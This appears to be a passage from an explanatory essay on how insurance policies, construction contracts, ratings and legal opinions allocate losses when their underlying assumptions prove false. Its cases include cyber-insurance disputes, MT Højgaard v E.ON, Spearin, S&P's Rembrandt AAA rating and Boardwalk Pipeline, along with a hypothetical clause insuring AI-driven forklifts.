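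The courts were slow to reach the merits. A federal judge dismissed Columbia's first lawsuit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. The dismissal left open whether the exclusion was acceptable (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in 2016. A year later, Columbia was still arguing about whether that case should wait for a parallel state court case (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*).

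The city of Hamilton, in Canada, had a policy that tied cover more closely to the cause of a loss. Ransomware attackers struck the city in February 2024, and recovery cost C$18.3 million. Its insurer refused to pay because the city hadn't finished introducing multi-factor authentication (MFA). Global News (2025) reported that the policy excluded losses where the absence of MFA was the root cause of the breach. Under that wording, an incomplete rollout rules out cover only if the missing MFA explains how the attackers got in. An outside review commissioned by the city found that the refusal was in line with the policy, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025). CHCH put the refused claim at $5 million, so the city would have borne most of the cost even if the insurer had paid in full.

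*Merck v. Ace* concerned an assumption about the outside world. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies in many countries, and the US and UK governments later blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Some of its insurers relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government, which in effect left the risk of war with Merck. The dispute was over whether NotPetya counted as war.

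A New Jersey appeal court ruled for Merck in May 2023. It read the exclusion as requiring some kind of military action, and held that a cyberattack on a seller of accounting software didn't qualify, even assuming Russia was responsible. The insurers appealed again, but the parties settled in early 2024 and the Supreme Court of New Jersey dismissed the appeals in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*. The settlement left a reasoned decision in place, which the agreed order in the ICS case did not.

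Insurers can respond to such a defeat by rewriting their policies. Lloyd's of London had already told insurers in its market to start explicitly excluding certain state-backed cyberattacks in March 2023, and some insurers have since written exclusions for AI.

### Sublimits

Under a sublimit, the insurer pays up to a lower cap and the policyholder bears the rest of the loss. If the insurer of the $50 million control system capped its payment at $1 million for failures caused by a false assumption, the unproven part of its expected loss would fall from $100,000 to $2,000. To apply the cap, the insurer would have to prove that a false assumption caused the failure and that the policy's wording applied the cap to the cover the policyholder was claiming under.

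A ransomware attack in May 2022 cost CiCi Enterprises, a pizza restaurant company, more than $1.2 million. Its insurer, HSB, accepted that the policy covered the attack, including under a section on extortion, but argued that a ransomware sublimit capped the payment at $250,000. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected that argument in *CiCi Enterprises v. HSB*. According to the law firm Nossaman's *Court Rejects Insurer’s Attempt to Cap Cyber Extortion Coverage*, the judge stressed the lack of explicit language in the sublimit. Insurance Business' *Court blocks HSB's ransomware sub-limit in first-of-its-kind cyber ruling* concludes that courts won't fill gaps in the wording for the insurer.

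An insurer can also offer to remove a sublimit in return for better security. The law firm Taft's *Policyholder Files Suit for Cyber Attack* describes a lawsuit that the company Conesys filed in Los Angeles in March 2025. In its quote, the insurer offered to remove a sublimit on extortion losses if Conesys put MFA on its systems. Conesys alleges that it had done so and told the insurer within 60 days, but that the insurer applied the sublimit anyway after an attack.

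### When the breach had nothing to do with the loss

US states differ on when a false statement or breach of warranty lets an insurer avoid paying. In Illinois, an insurer can rescind a policy over a false answer that played no part in the loss, because the test concerns the insurer's decision to accept the risk. In New York, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of a loss the policy covers. Missouri law is stricter on life insurers, which can rely on a false statement only if the matter misrepresented contributed to the death.

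In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 changed the rules for business policies from August 2016. It treats false answers and broken terms differently.

An applicant must make a fair presentation of the risk. If it doesn't, the insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would otherwise have refused the policy or sold it on different terms. If the failure was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can avoid the policy (treat it as never having existed) and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done. If it would have refused the policy, it can avoid it but must return the premium. If it charged £20,000 but would have charged £30,000, it can pay only two-thirds of each claim.

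None of this depends on what caused the loss. If Travelers' allegations were true, ICS might have done no better in London, because the attestation had described MFA as a minimum requirement for any policy. The Act would have helped a company whose insurer was willing to take the risk at a higher price.

The Act is much more lenient about broken terms. Breach of a warranty now generally suspends cover until the policyholder puts it right, so the ship from Liverpool would probably have been insured again once it had its full crew. Section 11 applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that actually occurred in the circumstances in which it occurred. The section doesn't apply to terms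 that define the risk as a whole, such as a restriction to commercial use.

The test is still demanding, because the policyholder has to prove that the breach *could not* have mattered. Under it, Cottage Health might have kept its cover despite a badly timed policy review, but not despite a factory setting that let anyone in. In *Mok Petro v. Argo* (2024), a judge suggested that the comparison is with compliance with the whole term, not only the part that the policyholder broke, which would make the test harder to meet. That remark didn't decide the case, so later courts may take another view. Businesses can also agree to stricter rules than section 11, as long as the wording is clear and the insurer draws attention to it beforehand.

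### One clause about an AI system, written two ways

Suppose a warehouse company insures an AI system that drives its forklifts. The vendor's safety case shows that the forklifts will stop for people as long as floors are dry, every aisle has lighting of at least 150 lux, and no more than twelve vehicles run at once. (Vendors often attach similar conditions to their own warranties.) The policy lists these as the Operating Conditions. The insurer could then write either of these terms:

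- **Strict version:** "The Insurer is not liable for any loss unless the Insured has complied with every Operating Condition throughout the policy period."
- **Causal version:** "The Insurer is not liable for a loss if it proves that a breach of an Operating Condition caused that loss."

In March a lamp fails in aisle 9, and the lighting there stays at 90 lux for two weeks until someone replaces the lamp. In June a fault in the steering software makes a forklift in aisle 2 turn wrongly and injure a worker. The aisle is bright and dry, and only eight forklifts are running. The company owes the worker £400,000.

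The two policies contain the same assumptions and rest on the same safety case. The insurer can refuse the claim under the strict version by producing the lighting records from March, but it has to pay under the causal version because the dark aisle had nothing to do with the accident.

The law where the company operates could soften the strict version. In England, the company would invoke section 11 and argue that a dark aisle in March could not have increased the risk of an accident in a bright aisle in June. If courts adopt the reading in *Mok Petro*, the insurer could reply that the Operating Conditions form a single term, and that complying with all of them reduces accidents in general. A careful buyer would therefore ask for each condition to be written as a separate term. In Illinois, the company might have less protection, because the statute's materiality test refers to misrepresentations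 and false warranties but not to broken conditions.

Suppose the accident had happened in aisle 9 during those two weeks. Under the strict version, the claim still fails. Under the causal version, the insurer must prove that the forklift would have stopped in better light, which could be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the software made its decision. If the evidence is inconclusive, the insurer pays. The burden of proof could matter more for AI systems than for older machines, and an insurer that accepts the causal version has good reason to insist on detailed logs.

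The company can at least measure lighting. Seshia and colleagues wanted assumptions that a system can monitor while it runs. Such assumptions also make fairer conditions of cover, because the policyholder can notice a breach and fix it. A condition that the forklifts never meet an object unlike those in their training data would be much worse, because the company couldn't check it in advance and the insurer could invoke it after almost any strange accident.

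Neither version covers an accident that the insurer can prove was due to poor lighting. The company could ask for such accidents to be covered up to a sublimit of, say, £100,000. To price this cover, the underwriter would have to estimate how often lamps fail and how much worse the forklifts drive in the dark.

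## When a contractor follows a design standard that is wrong

The warehouse company could measure its lighting, but engineers seldom check some of their assumptions because they take them from published design standards. A whole industry trusts the equations and values in a standard, and few people would call a designer careless for using them. If one of the values is wrong, every design that relies on it may be too weak.

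In December 2006 the energy company E.ON hired the Danish contractor MT Højgaard to design, make and install the foundations for Robin Rigg, a wind farm of 60 turbines in the Solway Firth, between England and Scotland. MT Højgaard followed a design standard that was wrong. The foundations began to fail in 2010, and the two companies spent years in court over who should pay for the repairs.

### The error in the standard

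The Court of Appeal's judgment in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate and Renewables* (2015) explains how the foundations worked. Each turbine had a steel pile in the seabed, just over 4 metres across. A wider steel cylinder, about 8 metres long and weighing about 120 tonnes, fitted over the top of the pile like a sleeve and supported the tower. Grout filled the gap between them. Only friction between the grout and the steel stopped the sleeve from sliding down the pile.

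Designers can strengthen such a joint with shear keys, which are small ridges, usually of weld metal, that project into the grout. The keys can also make the joint more prone to fatigue, and six of the eight earlier wind farms that the court counted didn't use them. Researchers at the University of Aalborg had tested joints with and without keys against the rocking force of wind and waves and concluded that the keys were unnecessary. They hadn't tested whether a joint without keys could carry the weight above it, probably because they assumed it could.

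Højgaard's designer, the engineering firm Rambøll, calculated this from J101, a standard for offshore turbines that the Norwegian certification agency DNV had published in 2004. One of J101's equations gives the strength of the friction between grout and steel, which depends partly on δ, the height of the tiny bumps on the steel. For rolled steel, J101 set δ at 0.00037 times the radius of the pile.

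Rambøll's dimensions imply a radius of about 2.15 metres, which makes δ, the roughness assumed for the steel, about 0.8 millimetres. Steel doesn't get rougher as a pile gets wider, so a rule that increases δ with the radius can be right for at most one size of pile. The UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables* (2017) puts the error in δ at a factor of about ten, and Keating Chambers (2017), whose author had represented E.ON, gives the same factor for the strength of the joint. With an error of that size, a joint that looked five times as strong as necessary would have had half the strength it needed. Rambøll had told E.ON in a memo that the joint could "easily" carry the load without shear keys.

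Højgaard had to appoint an independent certifier and chose DNV, which approved the design. That approval was weak evidence that the value of δ was correct, because DNV had written the standard that contained the error.

Højgaard finished the foundations in February 2009. Later that year the sleeves began to slip at another wind farm, Egmond aan Zee. DNV investigated, found the error and warned the industry that September. The same value had gone into the designs of several wind farms, so an insurer that covered more than one of them would have had an accumulation risk it probably didn't know about. In April 2010 the sleeves at Robin Rigg began to slip too. E.ON and Højgaard agreed on a €26.25 million repair scheme and left the courts to decide who had to pay for it.

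### One contract, two duties

The contract required Højgaard to work with the care and diligence of experienced professionals and to follow J101. It also required the works to be fit for their purpose, as determined by the technical requirements. One paragraph of those requirements stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

A duty of reasonable skill and care concerns how the professional worked. Following J101 was strong evidence that Højgaard had met this duty, because other competent designers trusted the same equation. A fitness-for-purpose duty concerns the result, so the reason the foundations failed makes no difference.

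The trial judge, Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart, found in 2014 that Rambøll had not been negligent, since it was reasonable to use J101's value for δ. Højgaard still had to pay, because it had promised foundations that would last 20 years. *Design Liability* (Robb, 2016) quotes the judge's view that a duty of care and a duty to achieve a result are "not mutually incompatible". The contractor must follow the standard as a minimum and then do whatever else is needed to achieve the result.

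The judge relied partly on two Canadian cases. In one, a contractor guaranteed that a roof would stay weathertight for five years, and was liable when it leaked even though the customer had specified the unsuitable material. In the other, a supplier promised that its water pipes would be free of defects from faulty design, and was liable when the coating failed even though the water authority had chosen it.

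The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2015. Lord Justice Jackson pointed out that most of the contract referred to a *design life* of 20 years, and a structure with that design life will probably last 20 years but may not. J101's target was an annual probability of failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. With 60 foundations over 20 years, the chance that at least one will fail is roughly 1% to 11%, if failures are independent and every equation is right. Jackson thought an absolute guarantee was odd next to such a standard, in a technical document that ranked fourth in the contract's order of precedence. He called the paragraph about lifetime, and a similar one elsewhere, "too slender a thread" to support it.

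Jackson also asked what more Højgaard should have done. E.ON's barrister answered that Højgaard had to "go the extra mile", but Jackson couldn't see what that meant. Højgaard could have used shear keys, since the contract left that choice to it, and the experts on both sides agreed that they would have made the joints strong enough. But nobody at the time had a good reason to think the keys were necessary.

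The court held that Højgaard did break one of its duties. The contract required it to show with test data that the joints could carry the load if it left out shear keys, and it ran no such tests. But the trial judge had found that the tests probably wouldn't have exposed the weakness, so the court held that the breach had caused no loss and awarded E.ON £10. Lord Justice Underhill saw merit in the trial judge's remark that E.ON could have run the tests itself for the trial, which might have settled whether they would have exposed the weakness. A customer who pays for a safety check and doesn't get it may recover almost nothing unless it can prove that the check would have found a problem.

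In August 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's result. It held that the paragraph promised either that the foundations would last 20 years or that their design could objectively be expected to last that long. The court didn't have to choose between these readings, because Højgaard had kept neither promise. The reference to J101 didn't help Højgaard, because the contract described its requirements as a minimum and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed to go further. Lord Neuberger wrote that courts generally enforce a promised result even if the customer specified or approved the design, because "it is the contractor who can be expected to take the risk".

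The choice between the two readings could matter in other disputes. CMS's *MT Højgaard* explains that the second allows for the rare random failures that J101 accepted. A contractor who had made only that promise wouldn't pay if a freak storm broke a sound foundation, but would pay if the standard's equation was wrong. By contrast, an insurer that pays only while a proof's assumptions hold covers the small risk that the model measured and leaves the customer with the risk that the model is false.

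Jackson's best point was that a contractor needs to allow for a guarantee in its bid, so the contract should have flagged it clearly. If Højgaard had seen a 1% chance of an error this serious in J101, the guarantee would have added €262,500 to the expected cost of the job, which a bidder that missed the guarantee would have left out of its price. The Supreme Court in effect answered that bidders should read the technical schedules. That is reasonable for companies of this size, but it doesn't make the chance of such an error easier to estimate.

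The contract's reference to 20 years also protected E.ON for much less time than it suggested. RPC's *Contractors and Insurers beware* (2017) reports that, in the Supreme Court's view, the contract would have barred E.ON's claim after a 24-month defects period unless there had been misconduct. The sleeves slipped about a year after Højgaard finished. If they had held for three years, E.ON would probably have paid for the repairs.

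### When the owner supplies the design

American law starts from the opposite position if the owner gives the builder a detailed design. The rule is named after the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918).

Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. The government's plans required him to move part of a sewer that crossed the site, and they prescribed the new section's position, size and materials. He built it exactly as specified. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the new section and flooded the excavation. The section burst because a dam in a connecting sewer had forced most of the water into it. The plans didn't show the dam, and neither Spearin nor the officials in charge of the contract knew about it.

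Repairing the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875, but Spearin refused to resume work unless the government made the system safe or accepted responsibility for future damage. The government cancelled the contract, and Spearin sued. The court upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered the $81,180.86 he had spent beyond what the government had paid him and $60,000 in lost profit.

Under the Spearin doctrine, an owner who prescribes how to build something implicitly warrants that the result will be adequate. General clauses that tell the contractor to inspect the site and check the plans do not shift the risk of an inadequate design back to the contractor. Most states have adopted the rule, according to Deninger and Mancini's *Welcome to the Party, Tex*. Texas was long an exception but now has its own version, which the parties cannot waive.

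The doctrine covers design specifications, which prescribe how the contractor does the work, but not performance specifications, which set a result and leave the method to the contractor. A contract can contain both, as the Federal Circuit's *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025) shows. A government drawing for a utilities plant required the contractor to match the existing foundations, which were 18 inches thick, but the new foundation had to be 43 to 53 inches thick. The court held that the drawing was a design specification, so the government had warranted the thickness. The ventilation requirements set only a result, so the contractor bore the cost of fitting in larger equipment.

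Two months later, a builder lost a similar argument in the Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025). It had based its bid for an Army building on drawings that seemed to show one central stormwater system. Maryland's rules required several smaller features instead, and the builder asked for another $1.8 million. The court held that the drawings were approximate and that the contract left the design to the builder. The builder also had to repay $418,406 the Army had already paid it.

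Goo (2026), a construction lawyer, argues that this decision weakened the doctrine and will lead contractors to bid higher and ask more questions beforehand. Contractors may respond this way, but the decision sets no precedent, and the distinction it applied goes back at least to a 1987 case.

A contractor can also give up the doctrine's protection by guaranteeing a result. In *King County v. Walsh Construction Company II, LLC* (2023), the Court of Appeals of Washington compared the wording of two contracts. In a 1923 case, a contractor had promised to keep a roof "in perfect condition" for ten years, and had to repair it even if the owner's plans were to blame. Walsh had promised to correct work that failed "to perform satisfactorily", but its contract also exempted it from providing engineering services. The pipeline it built for the county broke, and repairs cost more than $20 million.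 The court held that Walsh had not guaranteed the county's design and could argue that the design was the cause.

Højgaard might well have lost under the American rule too. E.ON had named J101, so a court could perhaps have treated the value of δ as part of E.ON's specification. But Højgaard designed the joints, could choose whether to use shear keys, and promised a result. The case differs from *Spearin* mainly in what the contractor agreed to do, and less in which country's courts heard it. A contractor who builds exactly what the customer has drawn usually isn't liable for errors in the drawing, but usually is if it promised that the result would work.

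### Why insured engineers avoid guarantees

Engineers and architects buy professional indemnity insurance, which mainly covers claims of careless work. Robb notes that these policies don't usually pay for claims based on a duty stricter than reasonable skill and care. Stephanie Canham, a construction lawyer, writes in Building that professional indemnity insurers traditionally refuse to cover fitness for purpose, and that contract negotiators strongly oppose any hint of it.

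A policy can exclude liability that the policyholder takes on under a guarantee or other contractual promise, except where the policyholder would have been liable anyway. If an engineer guarantees a bridge and also designs it carelessly, the exception preserves cover, because the engineer would have been liable for the error without the guarantee. The exception wouldn't have helped a contractor in Højgaard's position. The court found no negligence, so Højgaard owed €26.25 million only because of its promise.

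Insurers can use past claims to estimate how often engineers make careless mistakes, but the cost of a guarantee depends on what the engineer agrees to sign. If insurers covered every guarantee at the same premium, firms could win business by promising more and leave the insurer to pay.

Robb explains that a contractor often hires a professional designer who promises only reasonable skill and care. If the designer follows a faulty standard without being negligent, the customer can claim from the contractor, but the contractor can't pass the claim on to the designer. Contractors therefore have good reason to limit their promises to what their designers will also promise and their insurers will cover.

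A guarantee can be worth less to the customer than a duty of care. Suppose an engineering firm has £2 million in assets and £10 million of professional indemnity cover, and its design causes a £10 million loss. The insurer pays if the customer can prove negligence. But if the customer can prove only that the firm broke a guarantee, the insurance may not cover the loss, and the customer would then recover at most £2 million and the firm would go bankrupt. Guarantees are still useful because proving that a system failed is usually easier and cheaper than proving that its designer was careless. A careful customer would ask for both promises and check which of them the insurance covers.

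After the Højgaard decision, CMS suggested that contractors add a clause to their main conditions so that nothing in the schedules imposes a design duty stricter than reasonable skill and care. With that clause, Højgaard would probably have won, and E.ON would have paid for an error that neither company had made. CMS advised customers who want a guaranteed result to state that any standard they name is only a minimum. For American contractors, Bradley's *A Caution Against Over-Promising* (2023) recommends defining exactly what work a warranty covers, stating that the contractor isn't providing design services, and asking an insurance adviser what happens if the contractor is held responsible for someone else's design.

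### Being asked to guarantee that a system is safe

Suppose the warehouse company asks its forklift vendor to guarantee that the forklifts will stop for people. The vendor calculates their stopping distance with a value for tyre grip from an industry standard, but the value is too high for the warehouse's sealed concrete floor. A forklift brakes too late and destroys £300,000 of equipment. (If it hits a worker instead, the worker may have a separate claim, and compliance with the standard won't necessarily defeat it.)

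A brochure could describe any of three promises as "guaranteed safe", but the vendor's liability depends on which one it made. If it promised only to design the forklifts with reasonable skill and care, it probably owes nothing, as long as other competent vendors relied on the same value. It probably also owes nothing if it promised that the forklifts would comply with the standard, because they do. If it promised that they would stop within two metres on a dry floor, it has to pay, probably without help from its professional indemnity insurer.

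The vendor could offer something in between, such as a promise that the forklifts will stop within two metres on the floors listed in the contract, for two years, with liability limited to £500,000. This would put the risk of a wrong grip value on the vendor but cap the cost, much as the 24-month period limited Højgaard's promise. The vendor could then price the promise or look for an insurer willing to cover it specifically.

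Such a promise would also give the vendor a reason to protect the customer against undiscovered errors. It might lower the top speed or add a second braking system, even if it had calculated that neither was necessary. Shear keys could have provided this kind of protection at Robin Rigg, though with some added risk of fatigue. A vendor that owes only reasonable skill and care has less reason to spend money on such protection, because it isn't liable if it does what its competent rivals do. If they all rely on the same wrong number, their insurance gives them little reason to question it.

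## Ratings and professional opinions that rest on stated assumptions

A professional who owes only reasonable skill and care still has to decide what to check. Lawyers and rating agencies can't check everything, so many list their assumptions. If an assumption turns out to be false, a person who relied on the opinion may have no claim, because the professional never vouched for that assumption. How far this protection goes depends mostly on what the professional agreed to find out and what they already knew.

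### Forged signatures on a $50 million loan

In 2008 the New York lawyer Marc Dreier asked the investment firm Fortress to lend $50 million to Solow Realty, a property company he represented. Dreier would guarantee the loan. Fortress had already made two loans totalling $60 million in the same way, but this time it required an opinion letter, in which an independent law firm states its conclusions on specific legal questions. The law firm Dechert wrote that the parties had properly signed the loan documents and that the loan was binding on them. Fortress then wired the money to an account at Dreier's firm.

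Solow Realty knew nothing about this. Dreier had forged its signatures. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to twenty years in prison (Powell, 2017).

Fortress tried to recover the money from Dechert. A trial judge let the claim go ahead, but in November 2011 a New York appeal court unanimously dismissed it. The court accepted in *Fortress Credit Corp. v. Dechert LLP* (FindLaw) that Dechert could owe Fortress a duty of care without a contract between them. Fortress alleged that Dechert had addressed the letter to Fortress and knew that Fortress would use it to decide whether to lend.

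The claim failed because Fortress hadn't alleged anything that would breach that duty. Dechert stated in its letter that it had assumed all the signatures were genuine and had not investigated the facts. Fortress hadn't asked it to check that the deal was real. Dechert also had no reason to suspect a forgery, since Dreier was Solow Realty's lawyer and was guaranteeing the loan himself. Fortress's own lawyers had reviewed the letter before Fortress accepted it. New York's highest court refused to revive the case, according to Law360's *NY High Court Won't Hear Suit Over Dechert Ponzi Loan Advice*.

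Fortress could see from the letter that Dechert hadn't verified the signatures, and it could have contacted Solow Realty itself or paid Dechert to do so. The result is therefore less odd than it may seem, even though an opinion that a loan is binding is useless if the borrower never signed.

The *Fortress* decision doesn't protect every lawyer who assumes that signatures are genuine. If Dechert had noticed something wrong with Solow Realty's signatures, the court would have lost one of its main reasons for dismissing the claim. The same appeal court distinguished *Fortress* in a later case about a solo lawyer's opinion letter, which also relied on forged documents. *A Case of Negligent Fraud*, a New York State Bar Association article, criticises the court for accepting fraud allegations with little detail in that later case.

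### The AAA rating of the Rembrandt notes

The assumption in *Fortress* concerned a fact that the law firm hadn't agreed to check. In a dispute over investments called the Rembrandt notes, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had made an error in a number central to its own work.

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented this kind of investment in 2006. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, the trial judge, Jagot (2012), agreed with a description of it as "grotesquely complicated", but the basic idea is easier to follow. Buyers of the notes were in effect selling insurance against defaults by companies in two market indices. They earned premiums and had to pay out if a company defaulted.

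The notes also gained value when the credit spread, the market price of this insurance, fell. They lost value when it rose, because they had sold insurance for less than it now cost.

The notes sold A$15 of insurance for every A$1 invested, so a 1% loss on the insurance cost investors 15% of their money, and a 6% loss would cost them 90%. If the notes' value fell below 10% of the original investment, the notes closed and investors lost almost everything. The design relied on spreads returning to their long-term average, so that the notes could keep selling insurance after a loss until they recovered. ABN Amro compared this to a gambler who doubles the stake after losing, and said that you can usually "bet yourself out of the hole".

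ABN Amro wanted S&P to give the notes its highest rating, AAA. To qualify, the notes had to default in fewer than 728 of 100,000 simulated runs (0.728%). The result depended heavily on volatility, the input that controls how far spreads can swing in the simulation. Large swings are dangerous because they can push the notes below the 10% floor before spreads have time to recover.

S&P first chose a volatility of 35%, the figure it had used for a similar product, but at that level the notes couldn't get AAA with ABN Amro's other inputs. The bank told S&P in five written messages that the actual average was 15%, when it was 28% or 29%. Jagot couldn't establish how the bank had arrived at its figure. S&P believed the bank and used 15% in the simulations that produced the AAA rating. It did not calculate the average itself, although Jagot found that it could easily have done so.

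The experts at the trial agreed that a competent agency would test the notes under conditions it reasonably expected and under exceptional but plausible ones. A volatility of 15% fit neither description because it was only about half the historical average. Jagot concluded that without this error S&P could not have rated the notes AAA on any rational basis.

Other inputs were fragile too. Any one of these changes would have cost the notes their AAA rating, with everything else left as S&P had it:

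| Input | S&P's assumption | Change that loses the AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 15% | 25% |
| Spread at the start | 0.36% | 0.294%, the actual figure when S&P rated the notes that the councils bought |
| Time that spreads average only 0.40% | One year | Two years |
| Assumed gain from renewing the contracts | 7% | No gain |

S&P knew about the third of these when it gave its first rating. Jagot called S&P's choice of one year rather than two arbitrary, because its only basis was that one year produced a AAA rating and two did not.

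The 0.728% limit applies only if the model and its inputs are right, as with the proof in the $50 million example. Suppose an investor had thought there was a 10% chance that the inputs were seriously wrong, and a 20% chance of default if they were. That investor would have put the overall chance of default at about 2.7%, more than three times the limit for AAA.

S&P's original mistake about volatility was careless, but by October 2006 S&P knew that the old figure was untenable and had decided that it should use 25%. At the end of that month it nevertheless gave a AAA rating to a new version, Rembrandt 2006-3, without running any simulations, because it treated the notes as a copy of an earlier version. One senior analyst at S&P described the ratings as "analytical bs at its worst".

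### Who paid for the rating

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which took deposits from councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of the Rembrandt 2006-3 notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils. Spreads rose and stayed high during the financial crisis. When the notes closed in October 2008, the councils got back less than 10% of what they had invested.

Jagot found S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. She also found S&P and ABN Amro each liable for half of the nearly A$16 million that LGFS lost on notes it kept. Jagot rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame.

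The councils could recover their losses without pursuing all three companies. Jagot (2013), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)*, ordered LGFS to pay Bathurst's whole loss of A$932,957, because LGFS had also breached its duty to put the council's interests first. S&P and ABN Amro each owed the council A$310,986. Bathurst couldn't collect more than its total loss, and LGFS could recover a third of what it paid from each of the other two. LGFS's insurer had to cover its liabilities and defence costs up to A$20 million.

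Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the findings against S&P in June 2014 (Jones Day, *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals*, 2014), but allowed one cross-appeal about how to divide liability (Mondaq, *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*). A week earlier, a majority of the same court had held in another case that the Australian rules for dividing liability cover every claim for the same loss. The judges in the S&P appeal rejected that view (Mondaq, *Proportionate liability in Commonwealth legislation*). Some claimants may therefore be able to recover their whole loss from one defendant, which matters if the others are insolvent.

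S&P had no contract with the councils. It owed them a duty of care mainly because it knew potential investors would rely on its opinion, as the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* explains. The Federal Court of Australia's *Appendix 7* lists the effect of disclaimers among the issues on appeal, but S&P was still held liable.

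S&P probably would not have avoided liability by printing "assumes 15% volatility" under the rating. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* reports the appeal judges' remark that council officers "could never have asked the right questions" about such investments. An investment bank might have spotted the error, and CMS's *Financial lines* suggests that sophisticated investors, or buyers of simpler products, would find it much harder to show that an agency owed them a duty. But S&P's job was to estimate how risky the notes were, and stating the volatility assumption would have left the councils to do part of that job themselves. Dechert's letter, by contrast, left Fortress to make a factual check.

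### Opinions that leave out how little the speaker checked

A sincere opinion that contains no false facts can still mislead readers about the work behind it. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Omnicare* (2015). To offer shares to the public, the pharmacy company Omnicare had filed a registration statement in which it said it believed its contracts were lawful. Pension funds that bought shares sued after the federal government accused the company of taking illegal payments.

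The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension* (2015) explains that an opinion can still create liability if the company didn't believe it, or if the company left out important facts about what it knew or how it had investigated, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean.

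Justice Kagan, who wrote the court's opinion, gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. An investor would expect the company to have consulted a lawyer. If it hadn't, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement could mislead even if the company sincerely believed it. Investors who sue on this ground must identify the particular facts the company left out. The court sent the pension funds' case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

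*Omnicare* interprets one section of a US securities law, so it would not have decided the Australian case, but Jagot's reasoning was similar. S&P's rating implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care, and neither was true. Readers usually can't see the work behind a rating or opinion, so they rely partly on the belief that somebody competent has done it. A clear statement that nobody has checked a particular point corrects that belief, but general wording such as "this is only an opinion" doesn't, because readers still expect an opinion to have a basis.

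### A legal opinion that helped to buy out investors

In the Boardwalk Pipeline litigation in Delaware, a law firm disclosed some of its assumptions knowing they were doubtful. The people who stood to lose money had no say in whether to accept them.

Loews, an American holding company, formed Boardwalk in 2005 as a publicly traded partnership that ran gas pipelines. The partnership form was attractive because the federal energy regulator, FERC, allowed for corporate tax in the maximum rates it set for such pipelines, although many of the partners didn't pay that tax. In case FERC changed this policy, Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, had a right to buy out the public investors. To use that right, it first needed a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a "material adverse effect" on its maximum rates.

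In March 2018 FERC proposed to end the tax allowance. The trial judge, Laster (2024), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, lists four things that still had to happen before Boardwalk's rates could fall by a material amount:

- FERC had to adopt the proposal unchanged.
- It had to settle a related question about deferred taxes against the pipeline companies.
- Somebody had to bring a rate case against one of Boardwalk's pipelines.
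- Boardwalk had to lose that case and make a material cut in its rates.

If each of these had been an even chance, and all were independent, they would all have happened about one time in sixteen.

The law firm Baker Botts gave the opinion anyway. Its lead partner reasoned that rates depend on costs and the tax allowance counts as a cost, so losing the allowance would lower the maximum rates. In its letter, the firm stated that it was assuming FERC wouldn't amend its policy and Boardwalk's pipelines would charge every customer the maximum rate, though it knew that most of the rates were negotiated or discounted. The letter didn't mention deferred taxes, even though Boardwalk had said publicly to FERC that it couldn't assess the effect of the new policy until FERC decided how to treat them.

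A second law firm, Skadden, refused to judge whether the effect on rates was material, but advised that Loews's side could reasonably accept Baker Botts's opinion. The buyout closed on 18 July 2018 for about $1.5 billion. Hours later, FERC announced decisions that did not affect Boardwalk's maximum rates.

The investors sued Boardwalk, Loews and related companies, but not Baker Botts. In 2021 Laster awarded them more than $689 million, finding that Baker Botts's opinion was contrived to get the result the client wanted and relied partly on "unsupported counterfactual assumptions" (McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery Decision*). Some of the assumptions were practically the same as the legal conclusion they supported, according to the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026).

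The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in 2022 without deciding whether Baker Botts had acted in good faith. The partnership agreement protected the general partner from damages if it reasonably relied on professional advice, and the court held that the general partner had reasonably relied on Skadden's. Laster took this to mean that there had been no breach of contract and dismissed the remaining claims in 2024.

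In December 2025 the Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that Laster had read too much into its earlier ruling. Justice Traynor (2025), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, wrote for the majority that a lawyer giving such an opinion must make it "fair and objective". The majority upheld Laster's finding that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, so the general partner had broken the agreement by buying out the investors. Skadden's advice couldn't fix the defect, because Skadden had considered whether the opinion was acceptable but not whether it was right.

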